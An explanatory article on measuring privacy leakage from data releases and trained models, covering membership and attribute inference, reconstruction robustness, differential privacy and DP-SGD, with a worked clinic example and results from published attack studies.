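# Reconstruction robustness and attribute inference as measures of privacy in machine learning

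## What can a trained model or data release reveal about one person?

Reconstruction robustness and attribute inference measure how much a data release reveals about one person. The release may be a table of statistics, a synthetic dataset or a trained machine-learning model. Even if it contains no one's record in readable form, it depends on the records used to make it, and someone who studies it can sometimes reconstruct them. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) lists some of the best-known cases. The New York Times de-anonymised search logs that AOL had released, and two researchers did the same to a Netflix dataset. Summary statistics from genetic studies could be used to identify participants, and published census tables were detailed enough to reconstruct individual records.

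In privacy research, a mechanism is the procedure that turns a dataset into a release. It is usually randomised, so two runs on the same data can give different outputs. The target record is the one the attacker wants to learn about. In the table below, which a clinic might hold, the target record is Ines's.

| Patient | Age | District | Smoker | Diagnosis (code 1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
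| Omar | 34 | North | No | 2 |
| Petra | 52 | East | Yes | 7 |
| Lukas | 41 | East | No | 2 |
| Hana | 37 | South | No | 9 |
| Ines | 61 | North | Yes | 7 |

### What the attacker wants

Suppose the clinic trains a model on this table and releases it. In membership inference, the attacker already has Ines's full row and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer is a single bit, but it can do harm. If the clinic treats only one infectious disease, for example, everyone in the table has that disease. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to illustrate the attack.

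In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of Ines's row, for example that she is 61, smokes and lives in the North district, and wants to learn her diagnosis. In data reconstruction, the attacker wants the whole row. An inexact reconstruction can still harm her, for example if it gets her diagnosis right but her age wrong by two years. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, give the example of a photograph of a car, where a legible number plate is a breach even if the background is wrong. In their view, how much error still counts as success is a policy question that depends on the application.

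*Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) treats all three goals as reconstruction, differing only in what the attacker already knows about the target. An attacker who knows the target's entire row only has to infer whether it was in the data, which is membership inference, while one who knows every column but one has to infer the missing attribute.

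### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker with black-box access can send queries to the model and read its answers, which may include a confidence for every label or only the top label. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its parameters. Salem and colleagues describe a range of grey-box cases in between, where the attacker knows, for example, the architecture or which public model the developer fine-tuned. White-box access is realistic because developers publish models online or ship them inside products, and Balle and colleagues think it naive to assume that a motivated attacker will never extract them.

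An attacker's knowledge of the data matters as much as their access to the model. A casual attacker might have a few facts about Ines from social media and a rough idea of how common each diagnosis is. Most privacy proofs assume an informed adversary, who knows the mechanism and every record except the target's. This attacker has only a prior about the target, which is a probability distribution over what the missing record might be.

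The clinic publishes the mean age of its five patients, which is 45. Most readers learn almost nothing about Ines from this. The informed adversary knows the other four ages, which sum to 164, and so can multiply 45 by 5 and subtract 164 to find that Ines is 61.

Real attackers rarely know every record but one, and Balle and colleagues call this adversary unrealistic. They assume it because a defence that works against somebody who knows all the other records also works against somebody who knows fewer, so one proof covers many attackers. They also assume it because the definition of differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee, already includes this attacker. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, add that the assumption covers an attacker who has planted poisoned records in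 the training data.

Extending a bound from strong attackers to weak ones requires the records to be independent draws from one distribution, as Guerra-Balboa and colleagues state. Suppose Hana were Ines's sister and the two shared a hereditary condition. An attacker who knew neither row could then learn something about Ines from the traces of Hana's row in the release. The informed adversary already knows Hana's row, so a bound on what this adversary gains doesn't cover what the weaker attacker learns about Ines through Hana.

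### Differential privacy

The published mean revealed Ines's data because it contained no randomness. Any deterministic training procedure has the same weakness. An informed adversary choosing between two candidate rows can train once with each and see which result matches the released model.

Differential privacy (DP) therefore asks for noise, and it says how much is enough. Changing one record may change the probability of any output by at most a factor e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Formally, a mechanism M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

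Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The datasets here are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The factor e^ε is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure DP. Processing the output afterwards cannot weaken the guarantee. The values of ε and δ add up over several releases, so an (ε₁, δ₁)-DP release followed by an (ε₂, δ₂)-DP release of the same data is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-DP.

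All of this depends on the privacy unit, which is whatever the guarantee counts as one record, such as a person, a household or a document. Kulynych and colleagues insist that neighbouring datasets should differ in all the data about one unit. For example, if the clinic stored one row per visit and Ines came three times, a guarantee of ε = 1 per row would protect each visit but would allow a factor of e³, about 20, for Ines as a person.

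"Neighbouring" also has two common meanings. Under the add-or-remove relation, called "unbounded DP" in *A glossary of differential privacy terms*, one dataset has one record that the other lacks. Under the replace-one relation, the datasets have the same size and differ in one record. The same ε gives a different guarantee under each relation. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a pure guarantee of ε under add-or-remove implies a guarantee of 2ε under replace-one.

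### A worked example: randomised response

Randomised response is one of the simplest mechanisms with a DP guarantee, and it is older than DP. According to *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* (2026), Warner introduced it in 1965 as a survey technique against evasive answers, for questions with two possible replies. The version for m possible replies, which *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) presents as a multiple-choice generalisation of Warner's method, reports the true value with probability

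p = e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1)

and each of the other values with probability q = 1 / (e^ε + m − 1).

If every patient reports a diagnosis code this way, with m = 10 and ε = 1, then p = e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.232 and q ≈ 0.085. Each dataset holds a single record, so the neighbour relation is replace-one. A patient whose code is 7 is e times as likely to report "7" as a patient whose code is 3, which is the largest ratio that pure DP with ε = 1 allows.

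An attacker who knows nothing about Ines and considers all ten codes equally likely guesses correctly with probability 0.1. This is the baseline success, κ. After seeing Ines's report, the attacker's best guess is the code it gives, which is right with probability 0.232. The report more than doubles the attacker's chance of success, but the attacker is still wrong more than three times in four.

Raising ε from 1 to 5 makes the report true with probability 0.943. If ε stays at 1 but there are only two possible codes, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.731, against a baseline of 0.5. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on both ε and the number of values the secret could take.

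### Differential privacy as a limit on a test

The DP inequality can also be read in terms of a hypothesis test, and most of the sharper results about reconstruction use this reading. An attacker knows that the data were either D or D′, sees the output and has to guess which. With D as the default assumption, a false positive occurs when the attacker guesses D′ but the data were D, and a false negative occurs when the attacker guesses D but the data were D′. The true positive rate, also called the power of the test, is one minus the false negative rate.

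An attacker can bring one error down by accepting more of the other. The trade-off function records the best available bargain: for each false positive rate α, it gives the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach. Dong and colleagues built a form of DP directly on this curve. A mechanism is f-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every α, the lowest possible false negative rate is at least f(α). Ordinary (ε, δ)-DP is the special case

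f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α)}.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test's true positive rate can be at most e times its false positive rate. A test with a false positive rate of 5% can therefore have a true positive rate of at most 13.6%. Randomised response reaches this limit. Suppose an attacker tests whether Ines's code is 3 or 7, and guesses 7 when the report is 7 and 3 otherwise. The false positive rate is 8.5% and the true positive rate is 23.2%, which is e times as high.

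Many mechanisms add noise from a normal distribution, and for these Dong and colleagues defined Gaussian DP. A mechanism is μ-Gaussian DP if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. The trade-off function is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%, and at μ = 6 to about 0.1%.

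To get μ-Gaussian DP, the clinic adds normally distributed noise to the statistic. The standard deviation of the noise is the largest change that replacing one record can make to the statistic, divided by μ. If ages run from 0 to 100, replacing one of five patients can move the mean by 20 years, so μ = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 20 years, which makes the published mean useless. With 10,000 patients, the same protection requires a standard deviation of only 0.01 years.

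The whole curve carries more information than a single pair (ε, δ), sometimes much more. The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the redistricting data of the 2020 Census. As a limit on a test, that pair guarantees almost nothing, because it permits a true positive rate close to 1. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the guarantee from which the Bureau had derived the pair to calculate the pure-DP ε that would limit a test equally well. They got 4.25 at a false positive rate of 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. These limits are far stronger than 19.61 suggests but not especially strict, since an ε of 4.25 still allows a true positive rate of about 70% at a false positive rate of 1%.

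### How a model trains with differential privacy

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a model in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient for each one (the direction of parameter change that increases the error on that example fastest), and moves the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD, the standard private version, changes what happens between computing the gradients and moving the parameters. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes one step as follows, here in slightly different notation.

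1. For each example xᵢ in the batch B, compute its own gradient gᵢ of the loss at the current parameters θ.
2. Clip it to length at most C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to the sum normal noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate.
4. Divide by the batch size and update: θ ← θ − λg̃, where g̃ is the noisy average and λ the learning rate.

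*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that clipping has to come before averaging, because clipping is meant to limit each example's gradient separately. Adding or removing one example then changes the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping threshold C, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C, so noise proportional to C can hide either change. Clipping this way requires computing a separate gradient for every example, which makes DP-SGD slow.

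A training run repeats this step thousands of times on randomly drawn batches, and software called a privacy accountant calculates the guarantee for the whole run. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined one such run, an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4. The full trade-off curve caps an attacker's true positive rate at 61% when the false positive rate is 10%. Someone who knew only the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ could cap it only at 99.95%. Readers also cannot safely rank models by ε when the values of δ differ. Gomez and colleagues found that a realistic mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They recommend reporting μ instead, because Gaussian DP fits DP-SGD almost perfectly.

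### Why membership is the usual test, and where it misleads

Most empirical work on privacy in machine learning measures membership inference. One reason is that DP directly limits the success of a membership test, so the attack and the proof concern the same quantity. The other is that protection against membership inference carries over to the other goals. Balle and colleagues show this by considering an informed adversary who has two candidate rows for Ines. If this adversary could reconstruct her row with an error of less than half the distance between the candidates, the candidate nearer to the reconstruction would be the true one, and the adversary would win the membership test. Preventing every attacker from winning that test therefore also prevents reconstruction this accurate.

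Protection against membership inference also protects against reconstruction, but the reverse isn't true. Balle and colleagues found that values of ε far too large to stop an informed membership attack can still stop accurate reconstruction. This is little help where membership is sensitive, as in the clinic. But nearly everyone is supposed to be in a census, and a person's account on a social network is often public. People want to keep their census answers private, or the pictures they shared with a few friends. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues criticize choosing the noise to defeat membership inference in such cases, because the developer gives up accuracy to protect a fact that is already public.

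For these releases, it is most useful to measure how likely an attacker is to recover the answer or the picture itself. Balle and colleagues introduced reconstruction robustness for this purpose. It is an upper bound on the probability that an attacker's reconstruction comes within a stated error of the target record.

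## How is reconstruction robustness defined?

Balle and colleagues define reconstruction robustness (ReRo) through an experiment in which one attack R faces one mechanism M.

1. Fix the records of everyone except the target. Call this dataset D₋.
2. Draw the target record Z at random from the prior π.
3. Run the mechanism on D₋ and Z together, and give the attacker the output θ.
4. The attack turns θ into a guess R(θ). It succeeds if the error ℓ(Z, R(θ)) is at most η.

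The mechanism is (η, γ)-ReRo with respect to π and ℓ if, for every D₋ and every attack R,

Pr[ℓ(Z, R(θ)) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

The probability is over both the draw of the target and the mechanism's randomness. If the target is a person's age and the error is measured in years, then under a (2, 0.15)-ReRo mechanism no attack comes within two years of the true age more than 15% of the time. A good mechanism combines a large η with a small γ, so that even a rough reconstruction is unlikely. Raising η makes the attacker's task easier, so for a given mechanism γ can only stay the same or rise.

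The bound has to hold for every D₋, including the worst case, because the other records can affect how much a release reveals about the target. Suppose the clinic publishes its patients' median age. Ines is 61 and the other four patients are 34, 37, 41 and 52, so the median is 41. An attacker who knows the other ages learns only that she is at least 41. If the others had been 20, 25, 80 and 85, the median would have been her exact age, 61.

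The definition averages the attacker's chance of success over possible targets, so a mechanism can expose a few people completely and still have a low γ. For example, a mechanism might publish the full row of every patient with one particular diagnosis, which occurs in one person in a thousand, and nothing about anybody else. This raises the attacker's chance of success by only 0.001, although every patient with that diagnosis loses all privacy.

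### Baseline success

The best guess without the release is the record z₀ that has the most prior probability within η of it, and its chance of success is the baseline

κ = sup over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η], where Z is drawn from π.

The attacker can always ignore θ and make this guess, so no mechanism has a γ below κ, however much noise it adds.

If there are ten equally likely candidates and only an exact match counts as success, κ is 1/10. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle used this prior for most of their experiments in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023). They also describe an attacker who wants the number plate from a photograph of a car. If the plate has four digits and the attacker knows nothing about them, there are 10,000 possibilities and κ is 0.0001.

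With a skewed prior and exact matching, κ is the probability of the most likely candidate. Suppose 55% of the clinic's patients have diagnosis code 2 and 5% have each of the other nine codes. Then κ is 0.55, even though there are ten candidates.

A looser threshold raises κ. If Ines could be any age from 0 to 99 with equal probability, the best guess is exactly right 1% of the time and within two years 5% of the time. More dimensions lower κ, often dramatically. Balle and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only that the target is a d-dimensional vector of length at most 1, and who treats all such vectors as equally likely. The best guess falls within distance η of the target with probability η^d, which for η = 0.5 is about 0.001 in 10 dimensions and 8 × 10⁻³¹ in 100.

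*Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) points out that the baseline guess has to follow the same rules as the attack. If Ines is either 60 or 62 and an error of one year is acceptable, a guess of 61 always succeeds, so κ is 1. If the attacker may guess only 60 or 62, κ is a half.

When a prior is too complicated for an exact calculation, a developer can estimate κ by drawing samples from the prior and finding the guess that succeeds most often on them. Hayes and colleagues prove that with N samples, the true κ is at most 1/(1 − τ) times this estimate with probability at least 1 − e^(−Nτ²κ/2). For example, if κ is 0.001 and τ is 0.1, a million samples give more than 99% certainty that the true value is at most about 11% above the estimate. The number of samples required grows in proportion to 1/κ, so the method is impractical when κ is very small.

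### The best attack

After seeing an output θ, the attacker must name one record. The chance that this guess succeeds is the posterior probability that the target lies within η of it. Overall success is the average of these chances over all outputs, so the best attack makes each of them as large as it can:

R*(θ) = the guess ẑ that maximises Pr[ℓ(Z, ẑ) ≤ η | M(D₋ ∪ {Z}) = θ].

Balle and colleagues consider only deterministic attacks, because an attack that chooses at random among several guesses cannot do better than one that always makes the best of those guesses.

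The attacker's best guess depends on the threshold and isn't always the most likely record. Suppose that after seeing a release, the attacker assigns a 30% probability to Ines being 61, 20% each to 70, 71 and 72, and 10% to 40. If the guess must be exact, the best guess is 61, which has a 30% chance of being right. If the guess can be off by a year, the best guess is 71, which has a 60% chance of success.

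For mechanisms that add normally distributed noise to a result, Margaryan and Gupta give the best attack explicitly. The attacker has a shortlist of candidates and calculates the noiseless result θᵢ that each would have produced. Candidate i then gets the score

log πᵢ − ‖θ − θᵢ‖² / (2σ²),

where πᵢ is its prior probability and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The highest score wins. Suppose the clinic publishes its mean age with σ = 2 years, and the attacker believes that Ines is either 61, with probability 0.2, or 41, with probability 0.8. Without noise the mean would be 45 in the first case and 41 in the second. If the clinic publishes 44, then 61 scores −1.73 and 41 scores −1.35, so the attacker guesses 41 although 44 is closer to 45. With equal priors the guess would have been 61.

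A strong enough prior can make the release irrelevant to the guess. With ε = 1, a randomised response raises the odds of the reported code over any other by a factor of only e ≈ 2.7. Under the skewed prior above, code 2 is eleven times as likely as any other, so the attacker should guess 2 whatever the report is. This guess succeeds 55% of the time, the same as κ. That rate is far above the 23.2% for ten equally likely codes, even though the attacker gains nothing from the report. Margaryan and Gupta make the general point that a high success rate may mostly reflect the prior, and that what matters is how far it exceeds κ. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues go further, arguing that ReRo can give misleading estimates of risk under realistic assumptions.

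The report can also reveal information when the success rate equals κ. If a patient reports code 7, the probability that 7 is the true code rises from 5% to 12.5%. This has no effect on ReRo, because 2 is still the better guess. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) criticises ReRo on these grounds. ReRo's baseline comes from the most likely record in the prior, so an attacker can reconstruct an unlikely record by sophisticated means without contradicting the bound. The paper proposes calculating the baseline for the specific attack instead.

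All of this assumes that the attacker knows the true prior. An attacker with a mistaken prior will sometimes guess worse and can never do better on average, so a bound that holds against the well-informed attacker also applies to the mistaken one. The assumption is therefore safe, but only if the developer's π includes everything that real attackers know.

A developer can greatly underestimate κ for images. Hayes and colleagues calculated a κ of about 10⁻⁴⁷² for a small picture of a handwritten digit, assuming that all images are equally likely and that the attacker must get every pixel right to within an eighth of the brightness range. Nearly all possible images are meaningless static, so an attacker who knows that the picture shows a digit has a far better chance. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* tested an attack that uses an image generator to supply knowledge of what real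 pictures look like. This knowledge significantly affected the attack's success, and existing bounds did not model the risk well.

### Average output or every output

γ is an average over the mechanism's outputs as well as over targets. In an earlier definition it was not. Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018), in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, studied models trained on data from people's phones, where each phone adds noise before it sends anything. They required the attacker's chance of success to be at most γ after every possible output, so that there would be no rare breaches.

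In the skewed example of randomised response, the attacker always guesses code 2. This guess is right 77% of the time when the report is 2 and 51% of the time when it is anything else. ReRo uses the average over reports, 55%, while Bhowmick and colleagues' definition uses the worst case, 77%.

With normal noise, the gap between the two definitions is as wide as possible. If the clinic's noisy mean came out at 53, the attacker would be more than 99.9% sure that Ines is 61 and not 41. Even if she is 61, the mean comes out that high only about three times in 100,000, so it barely affects the average. But more extreme outputs bring the attacker's certainty arbitrarily close to 100%, so no γ below 1 satisfies the stricter definition.

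Balle and colleagues chose an average over outputs because guarantees with a δ, and the related ones that developers use for DP-SGD, allow a small chance of a large leak and so cannot protect every output. Under pure DP the choice matters less, because the same general limit on γ applies to both definitions. However, the average can obscure rare, large leaks. If a mechanism published the target's whole row one time in a thousand, and otherwise nothing, an attacker's chance of picking the target from ten equally likely candidates would rise only from 0.1 to 0.1009.

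### What counts as a reconstruction

The error function ℓ determines which mistakes matter. For example, suppose a greyscale photograph of a car has brightness running from 0 to 1, and the number plate fills 2% of the picture. One reconstruction is perfect except that the plate is a uniform mid-grey, so each of its black and white pixels is off by 0.5. Another reproduces the plate perfectly, but every other pixel is off by 0.3.

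| What has to match | Blank plate, rest perfect | Perfect plate, rest wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels, with mean squared error at most 0.03 | Success (0.005) | Failure (0.088) |
| The whole image, exactly | Failure | Failure |
| The digits on the plate, exactly | Failure | Success |

Judged by pixels, the harmless reconstruction succeeds and the harmful one fails.

Perceptual measures come closer to human judgement. LPIPS, the best known, compares the two images' features inside a vision model trained on people's judgements of similarity. Balle and colleagues found that LPIPS agreed closely with pixel error on handwritten digits, but less closely on colour photographs. They also compared how a classifier labelled the target and the reconstruction. Reconstructions with a small pixel error got labels similar to the target's, but a reconstruction could get a similar label and still have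 a large pixel error.

An error function can also be much looser than exact matching and still accept only useful images. Hayes and colleagues tried accepting a reconstruction if 60% of its pixels were close to the target's, whatever the values of the rest, and people could still easily see the resemblance.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) treats these choices as one setting. The developer picks a representation, such as raw pixels, perceptual features or features for a particular task, and measures error in it. For text, Bhowmick and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to list the words a person has used on their phone. The attack succeeds if enough of the listed words are correct and the list includes enough of the words the person used.

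The choice of threshold for a successful reconstruction matters as much as the choice of error measure. For images, Balle and colleagues set the threshold at the average distance between a target and the most similar image the attacker already had. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this was a mean squared error of 0.0291. A reconstruction closer than that must contain something the attacker learned from the model. They call this threshold conservative because a reconstruction that misses it can still closely resemble the target.

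Any sharp error threshold gives odd results for errors close to it. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) describes an attacker who reconstructs Bob's picture to within 0.1% error, when anyone could have got to within 0.11% without the release. This looks like a complete breach if η is 0.1%, since κ is tiny and the attack succeeds, but if η is 0.11%, κ is already close to 1 and the release seems to add almost nothing. The paper proposes a definition with two error criteria, so that a guess made without the release can be judged by a slightly looser one.

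Balle and colleagues call the choice of error function and threshold a policy question, meaning that somebody has to decide what the smallest seriously harmful leak would be. At the clinic, suppose codes 7, 8 and 9 are all stigmatised infections. An attacker who announces that Ines has 8 when she has 7 has done most of the harm, so the error function should count any of the three as a match for the others. For ten equally likely codes, this raises κ from 0.1 to 0.3. The clinic would then have to estimate what a plausible attacker could guess beforehand, and agree with patients and medical experts on an acceptable rate of success. The general bounds can help with the last step, because κ is the only number they need about the attacker's prior knowledge.

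### Membership and attribute inference as special cases

Reconstruction becomes membership inference when the list of candidates is shortened to two. The prior gives probability ½ each to Ines's row and to another row that could have replaced it, and only an exact match counts as a success. κ is then ½, and the attacker faces the test from the definition of DP under the replace-one relation. Hayes and colleagues describe lengthening the list as moving gradually away from this test. The attacker must learn one bit to pick between two candidates, about 3.3 bits for ten candidates, and about 13.3 bits for a four-digit plate.

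The connection with DP is an equivalence if the two candidates can have unequal probabilities. Balle and colleagues consider every pair of records in which one is initially e^ε times as likely as the other. If no attack on any such pair does better than always guessing the more likely record, the mechanism satisfies pure ε-DP under the replace-one relation. The converse also holds, because an output of an ε-DP mechanism can shift the odds by at most a factor of e^ε, which can at most make the two records equally likely.

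For attribute inference, the prior contains only rows that fit what the attacker already knows. For Ines, these are the rows of 61-year-old smokers from the North district. The error is 0 if the guess has the right diagnosis and 1 otherwise. Kulynych and colleagues formalise the attack this way, with κ as the probability of the most likely diagnosis. A guarantee for an attacker who knows nothing about Ines doesn't apply to this attacker, because ReRo is defined for a particular prior. If 40% of older smokers in the district have code 7, the attacker can guess her diagnosis correctly with probability 0.4 before the clinic has released anything.

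## How is attribute inference defined, and when is a correct guess a leak?

The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, depends partly on a patient's genes. Researchers have built models that predict the weekly dose from age, height, weight, race, other medication and two genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson and colleagues studied an attacker who had part of a patient's medical record and tried to use such a model to infer the patient's genes.

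Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set out how the attack works when a gene is the only thing missing. The attacker enters the patient's known details into the model with each possible version of the gene, and notes how far each predicted dose is from the real one. Each version t then gets the score

Pr[t] · h(y − ŷ(v, t)),

where Pr[t] is how common the version is, v the known details, y the patient's real dose, ŷ the predicted dose and h the probability density of the model's errors. The attacker picks the version with the highest score.

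Suppose 80% of people have a common version of the gene and 20% have a rare one. For one patient, the model predicts 35 mg a week with the common version and 21 mg with the rare one, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 mg. The patient takes 20 mg a week. Without the model, the attacker would guess the common version, but comparing the patient's dose with the model's predictions raises the probability of the rare version from 20% to 71%.

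This attack can succeed even if the patient's record was never in the training data, because the model only has to capture accurately how the gene affects the dose. A correct guess is therefore weak evidence that the model leaked anything about its training records.

### Two definitions of advantage

To measure how much of the attacker's success comes from the training records, Yeom and colleagues defined a game.

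1. Draw n records at random from a population and train a model on them.
2. Flip a coin. On heads, pick the target at random from the training records. On tails, draw the target from the whole population.
3. Give the attacker the model, the number n, the population's distribution and the known part of the target's record.
4. The attacker names a value for the missing attribute, and wins if it is correct.

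Their main definition of advantage compares the two sides of the coin:

Pr[correct | target from the training data] − Pr[correct | target from the population].

They also give an alternative, which compares the attacker with someone who has no model:

Pr[correct with the model | target from the training data] − Pr[correct with the best guess from the population alone].

Suppose an attacker with the clinic's model correctly guesses the diagnosis of 60% of patients in the training data and 58% of people outside it, while someone without the model would be right 40% of the time. The attacker's advantage is 2 percentage points by the main definition and 20 by the alternative.

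Yeom and colleagues prefer the main definition because the score under the alternative rises whenever the model gets more accurate, even if it is equally accurate for everyone. In their view, an attacker who exploits a general trend succeeds because of a pattern that already existed in the population. The main definition does let an attacker raise the score by deliberately guessing wrong whenever the target seems to come from outside the training data. Yeom and colleagues accept this because an attacker who can do it has already inferred membership, which is itself a loss of privacy.

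An attack's measured success can rise under one definition while falling under the other. Yeom and colleagues analysed the warfarin attack for an attribute with two equally likely values and a model whose errors are larger on new people than on its training records. The result depends on how much the predicted dose changes when the attribute changes. The table applies their formula to a model with a typical error of 1 mg on training records and 2 mg on everyone else.

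| Shift in predicted dose | Correct, training records | Correct, other people | Advantage, main definition | Advantage, alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 mg | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 mg | 84% | 69% | 15 points | 34 points |
| 10 mg | 100% | 99% | 1 point | 50 points |

In the last row, the attacker is almost always right, but the attacker's advantage under the main definition is close to zero because the attack works equally well on people who contributed no data.

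Differential privacy (DP) limits an attack's advantage under the main definition. Any attribute attack can be turned into a membership attack by hiding one attribute of a known record, having the attack guess it, and declaring the record a member if the guess is right. Yeom and colleagues show that this membership attack has exactly the same advantage as the attribute attack, and that pure ε-DP under the replace-one relation caps every membership advantage at e^ε − 1. At ε = 1 that cap is 1.72, which has no effect because an advantage cannot exceed 1. Salem and colleagues give a tighter cap for (ε, δ)-DP under the same relation, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.46 at ε = 1 and δ = 0. DP places no such cap on advantage under the alternative definition.

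### Attribute inference and model inversion

Many papers call attacks like the one on the warfarin model "model inversion", but they use the term in different ways. Yeom and colleagues use it for attacks in which the attacker knows everything about the target except the sensitive attribute. Others use it for attacks that produce a typical input for a class, such as a recognisable face for one name in a face-recognition model.

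Salem and colleagues follow a third usage, in which attribute inference takes its target from the training data and model inversion takes its target from the population. Model inversion therefore measures the risk that publishing the model poses to people in general. They call it debatable whether this is a privacy risk, because the attacker may learn about people whose data nobody used, or even about records that don't exist. Which attack a developer measures would depend on whether they are concerned only with the training data or with the wider population.

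### How the attacks work

Most attribute inference attacks fill in each possible value of the missing attribute and see how the model responds. They differ in which response they look for.

The warfarin attack relies on finding a small prediction error, so it needs a model that predicts a number. If the model is a classifier, the attacker can use its confidence instead. An attacker who knows the correct label for Ines enters her row once with each possible diagnosis and chooses the one that makes the model most confident in that label. They can also multiply each confidence by the probability of that diagnosis for someone like Ines, so that a rare diagnosis needs higher confidence to be chosen.

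Another attack by Yeom and colleagues uses a membership test. The attacker fills in the missing attribute with each possible value, tests whether each resulting row looks like a training record, and picks the most common value among the rows that pass. This worked better than the direct attack on the warfarin data, but neither attack was effective on a set of Netflix ratings, where the missing attribute was whether a user had rated a certain film.

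*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) presents a white-box attack, which uses the activations of individual neurons inside the model. Suppose the attacker wants to find Hispanic patients in hospital data and has some other records for which they know the ethnicity. They mark all these known records as Hispanic, whether or not they are, and run them through the model. Some neurons still respond more strongly to the patients who really are Hispanic, because the rest of the record fits. The attacker selects the ten neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with the patients' true ethnicity. They then mark each target record as Hispanic too, and use a weighted average of the ten activations as a score.

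### Comparing the attacks with imputation

Since the 1970s, statisticians have used imputation to fill in missing survey answers from correlations with the answers they have. Few people considered this a privacy attack. Jayaraman and Evans asked whether attribute inference achieves anything more than imputation. Their imputation attacker has no access to the target model and trains a neural network on records from the same population that were not in the model's training data.

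The tests used two datasets. Census19 has about 1.7 million records from the US Census Bureau's 2019 survey data, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. Texas-100X has about 925,000 hospital records, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Each target model was a small network with two hidden layers, trained on 50,000 records.

On Census19, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, imputation was right 82% of the time, and the best black-box attack was right 83% of the time. That attack also included imputation, because it multiplied the model's confidence by the imputed probability of each race. The membership-test attack was right only 65% of the time, and attacks that used confidence but ignored how common each race is were right 6% of the time. Earlier papers had reported high success rates for such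 attacks without checking how much of that success required the model.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of harm when the sensitive value is rare. An attacker who guesses that nobody has a rare disease is nearly always right and exposes nobody. Jayaraman and Evans therefore measured whether an attacker could pick out people with a minority value. The attacker ranks 10,000 training records by how likely each is to have the value, and precision is the share of the top 100 that really have it. In Texas-100X, about 28% of patients are Hispanic, so random picks would have a precision of about 0.28.

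The table shows how precision changes as the attacker has fewer records of their own. The two combined attacks use a decision tree to merge the imputed probability with the signal from the model.

| Attacker's own records | Imputation | Confidence with imputation (black-box) | Neurons alone (white-box) | Neurons with imputation (white-box) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
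| 500 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

With 5,000 records, the model gives the attacker no measurable advantage, since the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 is within the variation between runs. With 50 records, imputation does worse than random picking, but the best white-box attack is right half the time. The model's confidence alone is useless throughout, with a precision of 0.28.

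The model also helps an attacker whose records are geographically skewed. With 500 census records from the least populated areas, imputation identified Asian respondents with a precision of 0.46, while the neurons alone reached 0.85. The model had been trained on a national sample, which compensated for the skew in the attacker's records.

These results complicate the use of κ as a baseline, because κ assumes an attacker who knows the true probabilities. Imputation with plenty of data estimates those probabilities closely. An attacker with only 50 records estimates them poorly, and so can gain a lot from a model that would give a well-informed attacker no new information.

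Even with 5,000 records, the model made a difference for some people that the averages didn't show. Jayaraman and Evans looked for patients whose probability of being Hispanic was below 30% according to imputation, but whose neuron score was above 0.9. About 76 of the 10,000 candidates met both conditions, and about 39 of those were Hispanic. Imputation would have placed all of these patients in the majority group.

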